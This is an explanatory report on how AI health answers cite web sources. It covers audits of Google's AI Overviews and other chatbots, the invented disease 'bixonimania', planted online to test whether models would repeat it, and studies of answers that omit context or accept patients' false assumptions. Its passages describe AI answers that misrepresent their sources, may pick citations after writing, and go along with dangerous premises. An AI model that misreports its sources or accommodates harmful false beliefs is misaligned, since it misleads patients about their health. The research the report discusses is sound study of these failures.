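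If they are right, a web page can reach a chatbot's users in a few steps. For example, a clinic may want to reach parents who are looking for autism treatments, some of whom search for stem cells. It publishes a page that has "stem cells" and "autism" in the title and answers the questions parents ask. When a parent asks a chatbot one of those questions, the page ranks well because it closely matches the subject. The chatbot's answer may then draw on the page and link to the clinic, whether or not the clinic has any expertise in stem cells.

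The researchers inferred the clinics' motive from the pages. Some clinics may have written them because parents kept asking, but the route would be the same whatever the motive.

Publishers have begun to write directly for AI answers. Jacques and colleagues report that practitioners call this answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation, without agreeing on what either term means, and that health organisations are among those investing in it. About three-quarters of the pages ChatGPT cited had schema markup, code that labels a page's contents for search engines. The median page was on a site with a domain authority of 89 out of 100, a commercial score that estimates how well a site is likely to rank in search results. The researchers did not examine pages that ChatGPT did not cite, so their results can't show whether either feature helped a page get cited.

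Many of the cited sources lacked the usual marks of careful publishing. Of these sources, 64.7% named no author, 60.8% listed no references, 70.4% had no statement of medical review, and 40.7% were undated or dated from before 2020. These marks are also a poor guide to which sources to trust. A statement of medical review appeared on 71.1% of the commercial health sites but only 13.4% of the government pages, so a system that favoured pages with such a statement would cite government sources less often.

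### A disease that does not exist

Sometimes a claim has no basis outside the pages that make it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to teach students where language models get their information. She describes the project in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team published blog posts and preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about pink, discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by too much screen time.

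The preprints contained many signs that they were fake, including a statement in the methods section that the whole paper was made up and a note in the acknowledgements thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and neither his listed university nor its city exists.

The first pages about the invented disease bixonimania went up in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays a report in the journal Nature. By April of that year, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, which encourages a model to treat it as real, and others came from questions about eyelid colour and blue light.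 Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots she tried suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, and bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

The disease then got into the medical literature. Osmanovic Thunström says that a peer-reviewed paper cited her work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which made the chatbots treat it as more real. In March 2026, a journal retracted a study of dark skin around the eyes. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". It does not name the disease, but the study's subject matches her account. The study's authors disagree with the retraction.

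For a while, a chatbot could have linked to a peer-reviewed article that supported a statement about bixonimania. The source would have met the usual standards of credibility, even though the disease does not exist. The case is weak evidence about today's products because it concerns one rare condition and chatbots from 2024, and nobody counted how often they mentioned it. Osmanovic Thunström planted her pages mainly to get them into training data, so some answers may have come from what the models had learned and not from a live search.

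### Google's health answers and its own search results

In the most detailed audit of health answers so far, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test based on realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote separate marking criteria for each question. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) got one for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches on all subjects, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

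About one in eleven overviews (327 of 3,481) cited no sources. Among questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high risk, including possible emergencies, 17.6% of overviews had no sources, compared with 6.4% among low-risk questions. Long questions accounted for much of this gap. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

The overviews that cited sources cited an average of 8.5, but they included only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results for the same questions. Commercial publishers made up a slightly larger share of the overviews' citations than of the ordinary results (2.0% against 1.4% for WebMD). The Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service made up smaller shares (4.7% against 8.0%, and 1.5% against 3.1%). The US National Institutes of Health was the largest source in both, with about 12%.

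To compare credibility, the researchers had a program score each page on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether the page shows a date and discloses its funding. The ordinary search results scored higher than the overviews' sources on four criteria and about the same on the other two. The largest difference was in authority, meaning an identifiable expert or a respected institution behind the page, where the ordinary results averaged 0.64 and the overviews' sources 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap is small, though statistically clear with more than 3,000 questions. Some of it may come from comparing the top five ordinary results with a longer list of overview sources, since pages lower in a ranking tend to be weaker.

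Xu and colleagues found the opposite on general searches. The sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results, although 29.8% of them did not appear on that page. Agnoli and colleagues point out that this study scored whole sites, not individual pages. The search subjects also differ, and Google has particularly strict ranking standards for health, so its ordinary health results may be harder to improve on.

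### How many statements the cited pages support

Agnoli's team then split the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point with its own group of citations. They used a program called HallOumi to compare each statement with the pages cited for it. One overview responded to a parent who had asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. It said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that instruction.

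HallOumi could score 12,175 statements and judged 47.1% of them supported. That figure is too low, because the program is stricter than people are. When two members of the team checked 100 statements by hand, HallOumi had accepted only 51 of the 67 that they considered supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and had rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (a specificity of 90.9%). A standard formula from epidemiology, made for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, corrects for both kinds of error:

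corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

The 56.7% covers only statements that had a citation and that HallOumi could score. Another 4,996 statements, 20.8% of the total, were factual claims with no citation at all. A further 2,618 were indeterminate, because at least one cited page was unreadable and the readable ones did not support the statement. The rest were headings and conversational text. Leaving those out, the overviews contained 19,789 factual statements:

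| Factual statements | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported (corrected estimate) | about 6,900 | 35% |
| Cited but not supported (corrected estimate) | about 5,300 | 27% |
| Cited, but support indeterminate | 2,618 | 13% |
| No citation | 4,996 | 25% |

The audit's central estimate is that about 35% of the factual statements are supported. Uncertainty in the correction alone gives a range of 28% to 42%. If every indeterminate statement were supported, the central estimate would rise to 48%.

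On the central estimate, more than half of what these overviews told people had either no citation or one that did not support it. The argument that users can check the sources therefore fails for those statements, even if the cited pages are accurate. The true share may be slightly higher, because HallOumi counted a paragraph as supported if half of its factual sentences were. The unsupported statements may still be true.

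### Why other audits give different figures

Other teams have measured how well citations support the claims in AI answers. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted.

Xu and colleagues broke overviews into 98,020 small claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Seo and colleagues compared single sentences with the pages cited for them, in 761,495 pairs, and judged that 30.6% of the sentences distorted the page or had no basis in it. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, looked specifically at medical answers. Jacques and colleagues report that it found 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that models that retrieved pages before answering also gave responses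 their sources did not fully support.

| Audit | Questions | What the researchers counted | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Small claims | 11.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | Expert forum questions | Sentence and cited page | 30.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Paragraphs and bullet points with a citation | 43.3% (corrected) |
| SourceCheckup | Medical questions | Whole responses | 50% to 90% |

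The SourceCheckup range sounds far worse than the others partly because a whole response fails if any one statement in it is unsupported. If a response makes ten statements, and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. About 65% of such responses would therefore not be fully supported.

Seo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in only 13.1% of citations, one of the lowest rates in the test. But it gave an average of 12.7 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure. If these failures were spread randomly, about 83% of responses would have had one, so they probably cluster in some responses. When the researchers also counted unsuitable sources and pages whose purpose didn't fit the question, such as an advertisement cited for a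 factual query, between 71.3% and 96.1% of responses had at least one bad citation, depending on the model. A Grok model had the highest rate, although Grok had the fewest links to clinics in the stem cell study.

The difficulty of the questions probably also matters. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier non-academic test of AI Overviews in which HallOumi judged 67% of statements supported. On their own health questions, it judged 47.1% supported. Within their study, the rate fell from 52.2% for questions with few marking criteria to 46.3% for those with many. Difficulty would explain much of the gap with the trending searches, many of which have simple answers.

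Differences between the graders probably explain the rest of the gap. Xu's team used a general language model, and Agnoli's used a classifier that rejected about a quarter of the statements people accepted. An audit's percentage therefore depends on how strict its grader is, so comparisons within one audit are more reliable than comparisons between two.

### Good sources and faithful use are separate

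Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources a system cited was largely independent of how well those sources supported its claims. A reader who sees a link to a government agency therefore can't assume that the answer reports the agency's information accurately.

Seo and colleagues found a trade-off across models between choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately, and none of the ten models did well on both. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3% of them. Claude Haiku misrepresented the page in 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable.

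The researchers describe the failures as independent at the level of individual citations. They multiplied the rates for misrepresentation, unsuitable sources and clashing purposes (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051) and got 0.42%, exactly the share of citations that failed in all three ways. But their other figures imply that misrepresentation and unsuitable sources coincide slightly less often than independence would predict (in about 6.6% of citations rather than 8.3%), which fits the trade-off.

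The same study suggests that a better model can represent its sources more accurately, but still depends on the search system to find suitable ones. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, misrepresented its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the company's standard model. It also gave half as many citations. The share of unsuitable sources was nearly the same for both models.

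One small model, GPT-4o mini, made all of these ratings, though it agreed well with human raters on samples of 200. The suitability score depends on the type of publication, so a careful pharmacist's blog would score the same as an unreliable blog.

### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Agnoli's team also graded the overviews' health content using the physicians' criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. An answer to one question might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and an answer to another might lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each overview met.

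The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with scores of 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Of the accuracy points they missed, 89% were for leaving out content that physicians wanted and 11% were for stating errors, so these scores don't measure the share of answers that were right. Physicians had also written the criteria to grade chatbot answers, which are slightly longer than overviews.

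The stated errors are more worrying than that 11% suggests. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that a good answer must avoid. An example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews made such a claim for 22.2% of these questions, or about 460. The rate was 35.4% for questions that needed a detailed answer and 13.0% for possible emergencies.

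A broader check for factual errors gave much better results, with 93.4% of overviews passing. But 28% of those that passed contained one of the specific claims that physicians had warned about, so the broad check alone misses many errors.

Google's overviews did much better on questions about possible emergencies. They referred the person to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 such questions, but failed to do so in about 21.

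Overviews whose statements had more support from their cited pages were no more accurate or complete than the others (correlation 0.01). Overviews without sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with sources scored 39.2%. Among the shorter questions there was a correlation, but it was very weak (0.06).

Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, and more than one may be right:

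- The pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so that following them closely doesn't make an answer better.
- Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may answer mainly from its training, so that the retrieved pages contribute little.
- The system may write the answer first and look for pages that agree with it afterwards, in which case the links don't show where the answer came from.

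Their data can't separate these. As they say, that would take a comparison of Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

The accuracy measure may also have hidden a relation between citation support and accuracy. The score mostly reflects missing content, and an overview can omit a lot even when every sentence in it is true and properly cited. The support rate is also imprecise, because it depends on about four scorable statements per overview and a classifier that often makes mistakes. Such errors pull a correlation towards zero. The result is therefore decent evidence that health answers with better-supported claims aren't better overall, but much weaker evidence that a supported sentence is no more likely to be true than an unsupported one, because nobody graded individual sentences for truth.

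The grading of harmful claims has not been fully checked against physicians' judgments. When OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-4.1 as a grader, it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another, and Agnoli's team reproduced that result. But the test covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. It did not cover criteria written for a single conversation, which make up about 85% of those in the audit and include the specific claims behind the 22.2% figure. Agnoli's team had no clinicians among its coders to check these criteria, and it advises against taking its figures as absolute measures of quality.

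In Seo and colleagues, all ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about fish oil and vitamin A, but their sources differed. Anthropic's models cited the National Institutes of Health and represented its pages faithfully every time, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80% to 100% of citations. Because the conclusion was the same, a user reading any one of these answers would have had to open its links to find out what kind of source it cited and whether it represented that source accurately.

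## Accurate statements that mislead

An answer misleads by selection when each statement agrees with the cited page but the answer leaves out a fact that would change what the reader concludes. For example, the sentence linking zinc to a 14% reduction in preterm birth omits that the result disappeared when the weaker studies were excluded. A program such as HallOumi would not flag this sentence, because it agrees with its source.

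Google's AI Overviews gave general normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity, according to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*. A reader whose result falls inside the general range, but outside the range for someone like them, could wrongly conclude that it is normal. Google removed some of its health answers after The Guardian reported on such cases in January 2026.

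### Whether this counts as misinformation

An answer made up of true sentences can still be misinformation if it implies something false. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation as information that "asserts or implies" claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted evidence at the time. The definition does not require any intent to mislead, so it can cover an AI answer.

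One argument for the wider definition is that implied claims can do more damage than false ones. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who tested how 130 headlines affected people's intentions to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical content not flagged by fact-checkers lowered intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation. The flagged items were more persuasive per view but got only 0.3% of the views. The most viewed story reported that a doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. Its headline suggested a link, but the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. Some of the unflagged content may not have been misleading, however, since an accurate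 report of a rare side effect can also put people off a vaccine.

The main argument against the wider definition is that it has no clear limit, because what an answer implies depends on the reader. A bare list of surgical complications may frighten a patient but won't mislead a surgeon. The National Academies committee itself warns that loose use of the term "misinformation" has hampered research, and cites a review that found 75 different definitions of it and related terms in health research.

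It is reasonable to call an accurate statement misleading if a critic can name the claim it implies and the evidence against that claim. For example, a critic might say that an answer implies "Removing both breasts will stop my cancer coming back," which the evidence contradicts. Saying only that the answer was incomplete is not enough, because it doesn't identify an implied claim.

### How the wording of a question changes what gets left out

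In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and the AI search engine Perplexity. They worked with physicians to design queries that a patient might search in good faith.

Thirty-nine queries were about 13 disputed diagnoses, including chronic Lyme disease, adrenal fatigue and wind turbine syndrome. The researchers searched once for each diagnosis by name alone and twice for its symptoms. The other 139 queries were about 28 procedures, from mammograms to heart transplants. In these, the researchers asked why each procedure is safe, why it is dangerous and what its complications are. They collected Google's answers on three days and Perplexity's on one. GPT-4o labelled what each answer mentioned, and the researchers spot-checked the labels and settled the doubtful ones.

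| Measure | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the dispute when the query was only the diagnosis | 100% | 100% |
| Mentioned the dispute when the query asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Similarity of sources for "safe" and "dangerous" queries | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Gave any statistics on how often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| Mentioned benefits when asked about complications | 6% | 10% |

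A query about symptoms assumes that the condition exists. Both systems could find the dispute, since they mentioned it every time the query was only the condition's name. With 13 diagnoses the samples are small (Perplexity's 69% is 18 of 26 queries), but a fall from 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

The similarity figures are averages of Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two answers share divided by the number of different pages they cite between them. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If each answer cited eight pages, a score of 0.16 would mean they shared about two, and 0.31 nearly four. The researchers give no comparable figure for two neutral wordings of the same question, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between searches.

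Two answers could cite the same page and still give opposite impressions. A page from Britain's transplant service covers the early risks of a kidney transplant. The answer about danger cited it for blood clots and nerve damage, which, according to the answer, can affect up to 5% of patients. The answer about safety cited it for the very low risk of getting cancer from the donated kidney.

### Why true sentences can leave a false belief

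Wong and colleagues think these failures all occur because the systems don't reason about communication as a good doctor would. For example, the systems take questions too literally. Someone who asks for the symptoms of adrenal fatigue probably suspects they have it, and would want to know that many doctors doubt it exists. A search for common failures of mesh hernia surgery returned a long list of ways the surgery fails, with no indication of how often it fails. If, hypothetically, 3% of operations failed and half of those failures were of one type, the most common failure would affect only 1.5% of patients.

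The systems also take facts out of context. They treat a page as a collection of citable facts, but its writer may have included a fact only to qualify it or argue against it. The context can include who paid for the page, and some answers about whether a medication works cited advertisements without identifying them as such.

The systems do not account for what a patient will do with the answer. One answer described a rise from 10.3% to 11.6% as "significant", which was statistically true, but a lay reader could take it to mean a large increase. Another began by confirming that antibiotics can slightly raise the risk of colon cancer, without explaining that studies had found an association but not shown a cause. A worried patient who read that might leave an infection untreated.

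The researchers draw on pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. Listeners usually assume that a helpful speaker will mention anything important, so they treat silence as information. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a reader thinks a condition is equally likely to be disputed or well established, and expects a helpful answer to mention a dispute nine times out of ten. If the answer lists symptoms and mentions no dispute, the reader should put the chance of a dispute at

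(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

But Google's overviews left out the dispute 44% of the time, not 10%, which raises the chance to 31%. Readers become too confident when they expect an overview to mention disputes as reliably as a doctor would.

Wong and colleagues did not test any readers, so the false beliefs are plausible but were not measured. They also chose queries likely to expose the problem, and nobody knows how often patients search for why a hysterectomy is dangerous. The products have since changed, and Perplexity was then running on a version of Llama 3.1, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for either product today. But omission is still a problem, since the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected in September 2026 scored far lower on completeness than on accuracy.

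### From a balanced page to a false belief

One query in the study was "should i get double mastectomy", about having both breasts removed because of cancer. Wong and colleagues don't name the page behind the answer, but University of Michigan Health's *Thinking About Bilateral Mastectomy for Early-Stage Breast Cancer* addresses the same question. It lists personal reasons for choosing the operation, including fear of a new cancer in the healthy breast. It also says that people who have both breasts removed live no longer than those who have only the tumour removed, followed by radiation. The operation does not change the chance of the cancer coming back in the chest, or of cancer elsewhere in the body. Doctors recommend it for some people at high risk, such as those with a BRCA gene change, but cancer in one breast does not put someone in that group.

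The AI answer included a cited line about patients who choose the operation for personal reasons such as "wanting to avoid the possibility of cancer returning". The line accurately described patients' motives, and the source supported it, but the answer left out the source's warning about who benefits from the operation.

A frightened patient could easily mistake the motive for a medical reason and conclude that removing both breasts would prevent the cancer from returning and so help them live longer. For most people with early cancer in one breast, that is false. Mayo Clinic's *Prophylactic mastectomy* says that for people not at high risk, removing the healthy breast "has little or no effect on overall survival". A patient who acted on this belief would face a longer recovery, a higher risk of infection and usually a permanent loss of feeling in the chest.

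Wong and colleagues say that, according to the source, the operation offers no preventive benefit over lesser surgery except in high-risk patients. But according to both the Michigan and Mayo pages, it lowers the risk of a new cancer in the other breast, though that risk is already small. Some people reasonably choose the operation for that reason, or to avoid the stress of future scans. The answer misleads only people who choose the operation for a benefit it doesn't have.

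### False assumptions in patients' questions

A user's question can itself contain a false belief. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in a set of patient-style questions about cancer. GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. Models wrote these questions to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of what patients usually ask.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 178-query study, used real questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to patients. The researchers had GPT-5 search 33,090 exchanges for redirections, in which a clinician rejects the patient's assumption and addresses a different question. It found 1,103, about 3% of the total. A physician checked 300 of these and found only seven that did not belong.

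The team then gave 100 of the questions to five models without web search. They measured whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it "accommodated" the assumption by still giving the patient what they had asked for. In an example modelled on the real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to see a doctor because diabetic feet can become infected quickly, so any instructions for removing the splinter count as accommodation.

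| Model | Corrected a false assumption (%) | Accommodated it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72 | 80 |
| MedGemma-27b | 71 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 74 |

At least 61% of GPT-5's answers must have done both, since 88% and 73% add up to 161%. Its answer for the woman with the splinter included a warning about infection, followed by an explanation of how to proceed. Such warnings can also be easy to miss. Physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that corrected an assumption, and in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

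GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample of labels for each measure. The second measure is strict, because an answer that tells the woman to go to an emergency department still fails if it also describes how to remove a splinter. This study didn't test readers either, so we don't know whether patients would follow the warning or the instructions.

When the researchers gave the five models retrieved passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference, all of them accommodated fewer false assumptions but also corrected fewer. GPT-5's correction rate fell from 88% to 75%, and MedGemma's from 71% to 36%. Even when the prompt listed the patient's false assumptions, GPT-5 accommodated them in 60% of answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for answering the question as asked.

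Reasoning models do only slightly better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested several on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. With reasoning turned on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. The researchers also examined 240 answers in which two smaller models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model had left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts.

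### Whether an answer should keep to the question

Wong and colleagues argue against the view that a system should answer only what the user asked. On that view, a patient who searches for complications may already know the benefits, unrequested information can be patronising and clutter the answer, and anyone who wants more can open the links. They reply that people tend to search for confirmation of what they already believe, and that good health literacy does not fully prevent this. They add that experts can use specialised tools, so experts' needs shouldn't decide what everyone else sees.

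A more serious difficulty is that systems often correct people who are right. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports that methods which catch more false assumptions also tend to reject more true ones. When checking assumptions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. The researchers also read 100 real chatbot questions and found false assumptions in only about 13%. At that rate, a method has to gain 6.7 points on questions with false assumptions to offset each point it loses on the rest (0.87 / 0.13), and by that measure simply answering the question did best.

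That calculation weights all mistakes equally. In medicine, failing to correct a dangerous belief can do far more harm than an unnecessary correction. Wang and colleagues also expect false assumptions to be more common in medical questions, because lay users know less about the subject. Overcorrection is also not inevitable. Sambara and colleagues checked GPT-5's answers to 50 questions that clinicians had answered directly and found no needless redirection.

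The objection is a weak argument against adding context. Stating how rare a complication is takes one sentence and barely inconveniences a patient who already knows. Links can't replace that sentence for a patient who doesn't know to look for the information. The objection is stronger against declining to answer the original question, because that requires a judgment about the patient that models often get wrong. Declining is easier to justify when the danger is clear, as with an injured toe and insulin. In less clear cases, a system could ask the patient a question before answering.

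## Whether lay readers can check an answer

The last two premises of the checking argument are that users open the cited page and that they can judge it. Whether they open it is easier to measure, because browsing data records clicks.

### How often people open the links

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. When a Google search in March 2025 produced an AI summary, they clicked on one of its sources on only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%).

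The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google showed them more often for questions and long searches, and people who ask a question may click less anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison, but it is probably a little low. Pew re-ran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some users may never have seen the summary that Pew counted. Pew also tracked only the first three sources in each summary. The figure covers all subjects, and people may check health information more often than a film's release date. Even if the rate for health were ten times as high, users would leave the sources unopened nine times out of ten.

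Surveys can ask whether people check answers by any means, not just by following the links. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people through Prolific in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 19% said they had cross-checked it, compared with about half of search engine users. Because there were so few chatbot users, the true share among them could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%. People probably also use search engines more often, which gives them more chances to check.

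Chatbot users were less likely to have followed the advice they got (48% against 63%), which Yun and Bickmore interpret as caution. But 30 of the 63 chatbot users had followed advice and only 12 had cross-checked, so at least 18 acted on advice without checking it. Some of that advice was about diet or exercise, where a mistake usually matters less than with medication.

### Where a lay reader has to stop

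Suppose an answer states that zinc supplements reduce premature birth by 14%, and a pregnant woman opens the link to the 2010 report on preterm birth, which gives the same figure. A clinician would take several steps to check the claim, each of which the woman could begin but not finish.

| Step | What a clinician would ask | How far a lay reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Are these randomised trials, and are they good ones? | She can find the word "trials", but can't tell which trials have a high risk of bias. |
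| Population | Do the women in the trials resemble this patient? | She can look for where they lived, but can't tell whether her own diet gives her enough zinc. |
| Dose | Did the trials use the dose she would take? | She can compare a bottle with the page, if the page gives a dose, but can't judge whether a difference matters. |
| Guideline date | Has newer evidence or advice replaced this? | She can see that the report is from 2010, but not whether anything has superseded it. |

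Without training, she could go wrong even when checking the date, which looks like the easiest step because she can search for something newer. If she finds Cochrane's 2021 update, she will see an estimated reduction of 13%, which seems to confirm the 14%. But the confidence interval now includes no effect, so she could take the update as support for a claim it undermines.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls statements "esoteric" when a novice is in no position to know whether they are true. He distinguishes statements that use technical terms the novice doesn't understand, such as "the confidence interval includes 1", from statements in plain words that the novice still can't assess, such as "these trials were badly run". Simpler writing would help the novice with the first kind but not the second.

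She could also skip the numbers and accept Cochrane's conclusion that there isn't enough evidence of a benefit. That would give her a good answer, but she would be trusting Cochrane instead of checking the evidence. She would then need a reason to trust Cochrane more than the page that recommends zinc.

### Choosing whom to believe

Goldman's paper is about this problem. A novice hears two experts disagree and can't settle the question herself, so she has to decide which of them is more credible. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

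1. The arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Goldman was writing about human experts. When an AI system combines several pages into one answer, most of the evidence he describes becomes weaker or disappears, and the reader may not even learn that the pages disagreed.

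Of the ways lay readers can check an answer, judging its arguments is the one AI weakens most. Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. A single AI answer usually contains no such exchange, so the reader has only its style to go on. Goldman warns that style is a poor guide even with people, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. It is a poor guide to AI answers too, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

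Agreement is more deceptive, because an answer with eight links looks as though eight experts support it. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second opinion adds anything. If X and Y both assert a claim H, the strength of their combined evidence is

When two web pages, X and Y, make the same medical claim, the strength of their combined evidence for it is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that X makes the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that X makes it if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X already makes the claim. If Y copies X whether or not the claim is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. A reader who can't tell whether Y copied X therefore can't tell how much support the second page adds.

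Suppose a web page is four times as likely to include a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. For a reader who starts at even odds, finding the claim on that page raises its probability to 80%. Finding it on a second page, equally reliable and independent of the first, raises it to 94%. But if the second page was copied from the first, it would include the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 80%, however many copies the reader finds.

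In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that this principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. But he agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea. Counting sources is a particularly bad way to check AI answers. A paper that cited the fake research on bixonimania, a made-up disease, appeared to confirm that the disease was real. And if a system chooses its links after writing the answer, it can usually find a few pages that agree, whether the claim is true or false, so the number of links is little evidence that the answer is right.

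Credentials and interests are more useful checks, but only for a reader who looks at the sources. She can see whether a link leads to a national health agency or to a clinic that sells the treatment. Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published cancer drug research, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But an AI answer may misreport the agency's page, so the agency's credentials don't carry over to the answer. And if the answer mixes sentences from the agency and the clinic, a reader who doesn't follow the links can't tell which are which.

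Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because some expert claims become easy to check later. For example, people who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Medical advice is rarely this easy to check. A woman who takes zinc and gives birth on time can't know whether she would have done so without it. A good record on one subject also may not carry over to another, as GPT-5's results on COVID-19 and on home remedies showed.

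Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that lay readers can't use Goldman's evidence as he intends, even when the experts are human, because using it properly takes expertise. For example, to know whether scientists agree independently or merely follow one another, a person has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other's work. Levy accepts that people use this kind of evidence, but thinks they use it to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. People who trust mainstream medicine notice the credentials it awards, while those who distrust COVID-19 vaccines can point to credentialed critics.

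Levy's argument is strongest for long-running disputes in which both sides have impressive experts. Many health questions aren't disputes of this kind, and a person can usually do well on them just by preferring official sources. The argument still suggests that links give the least protection to people who already trust the wrong sources.

### What lay readers notice on their own

Readers who can't verify a claim might still sense that an answer is poor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 300 people (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025). They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. Each participant saw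 ten questions with answers, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

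| Participants' ratings | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
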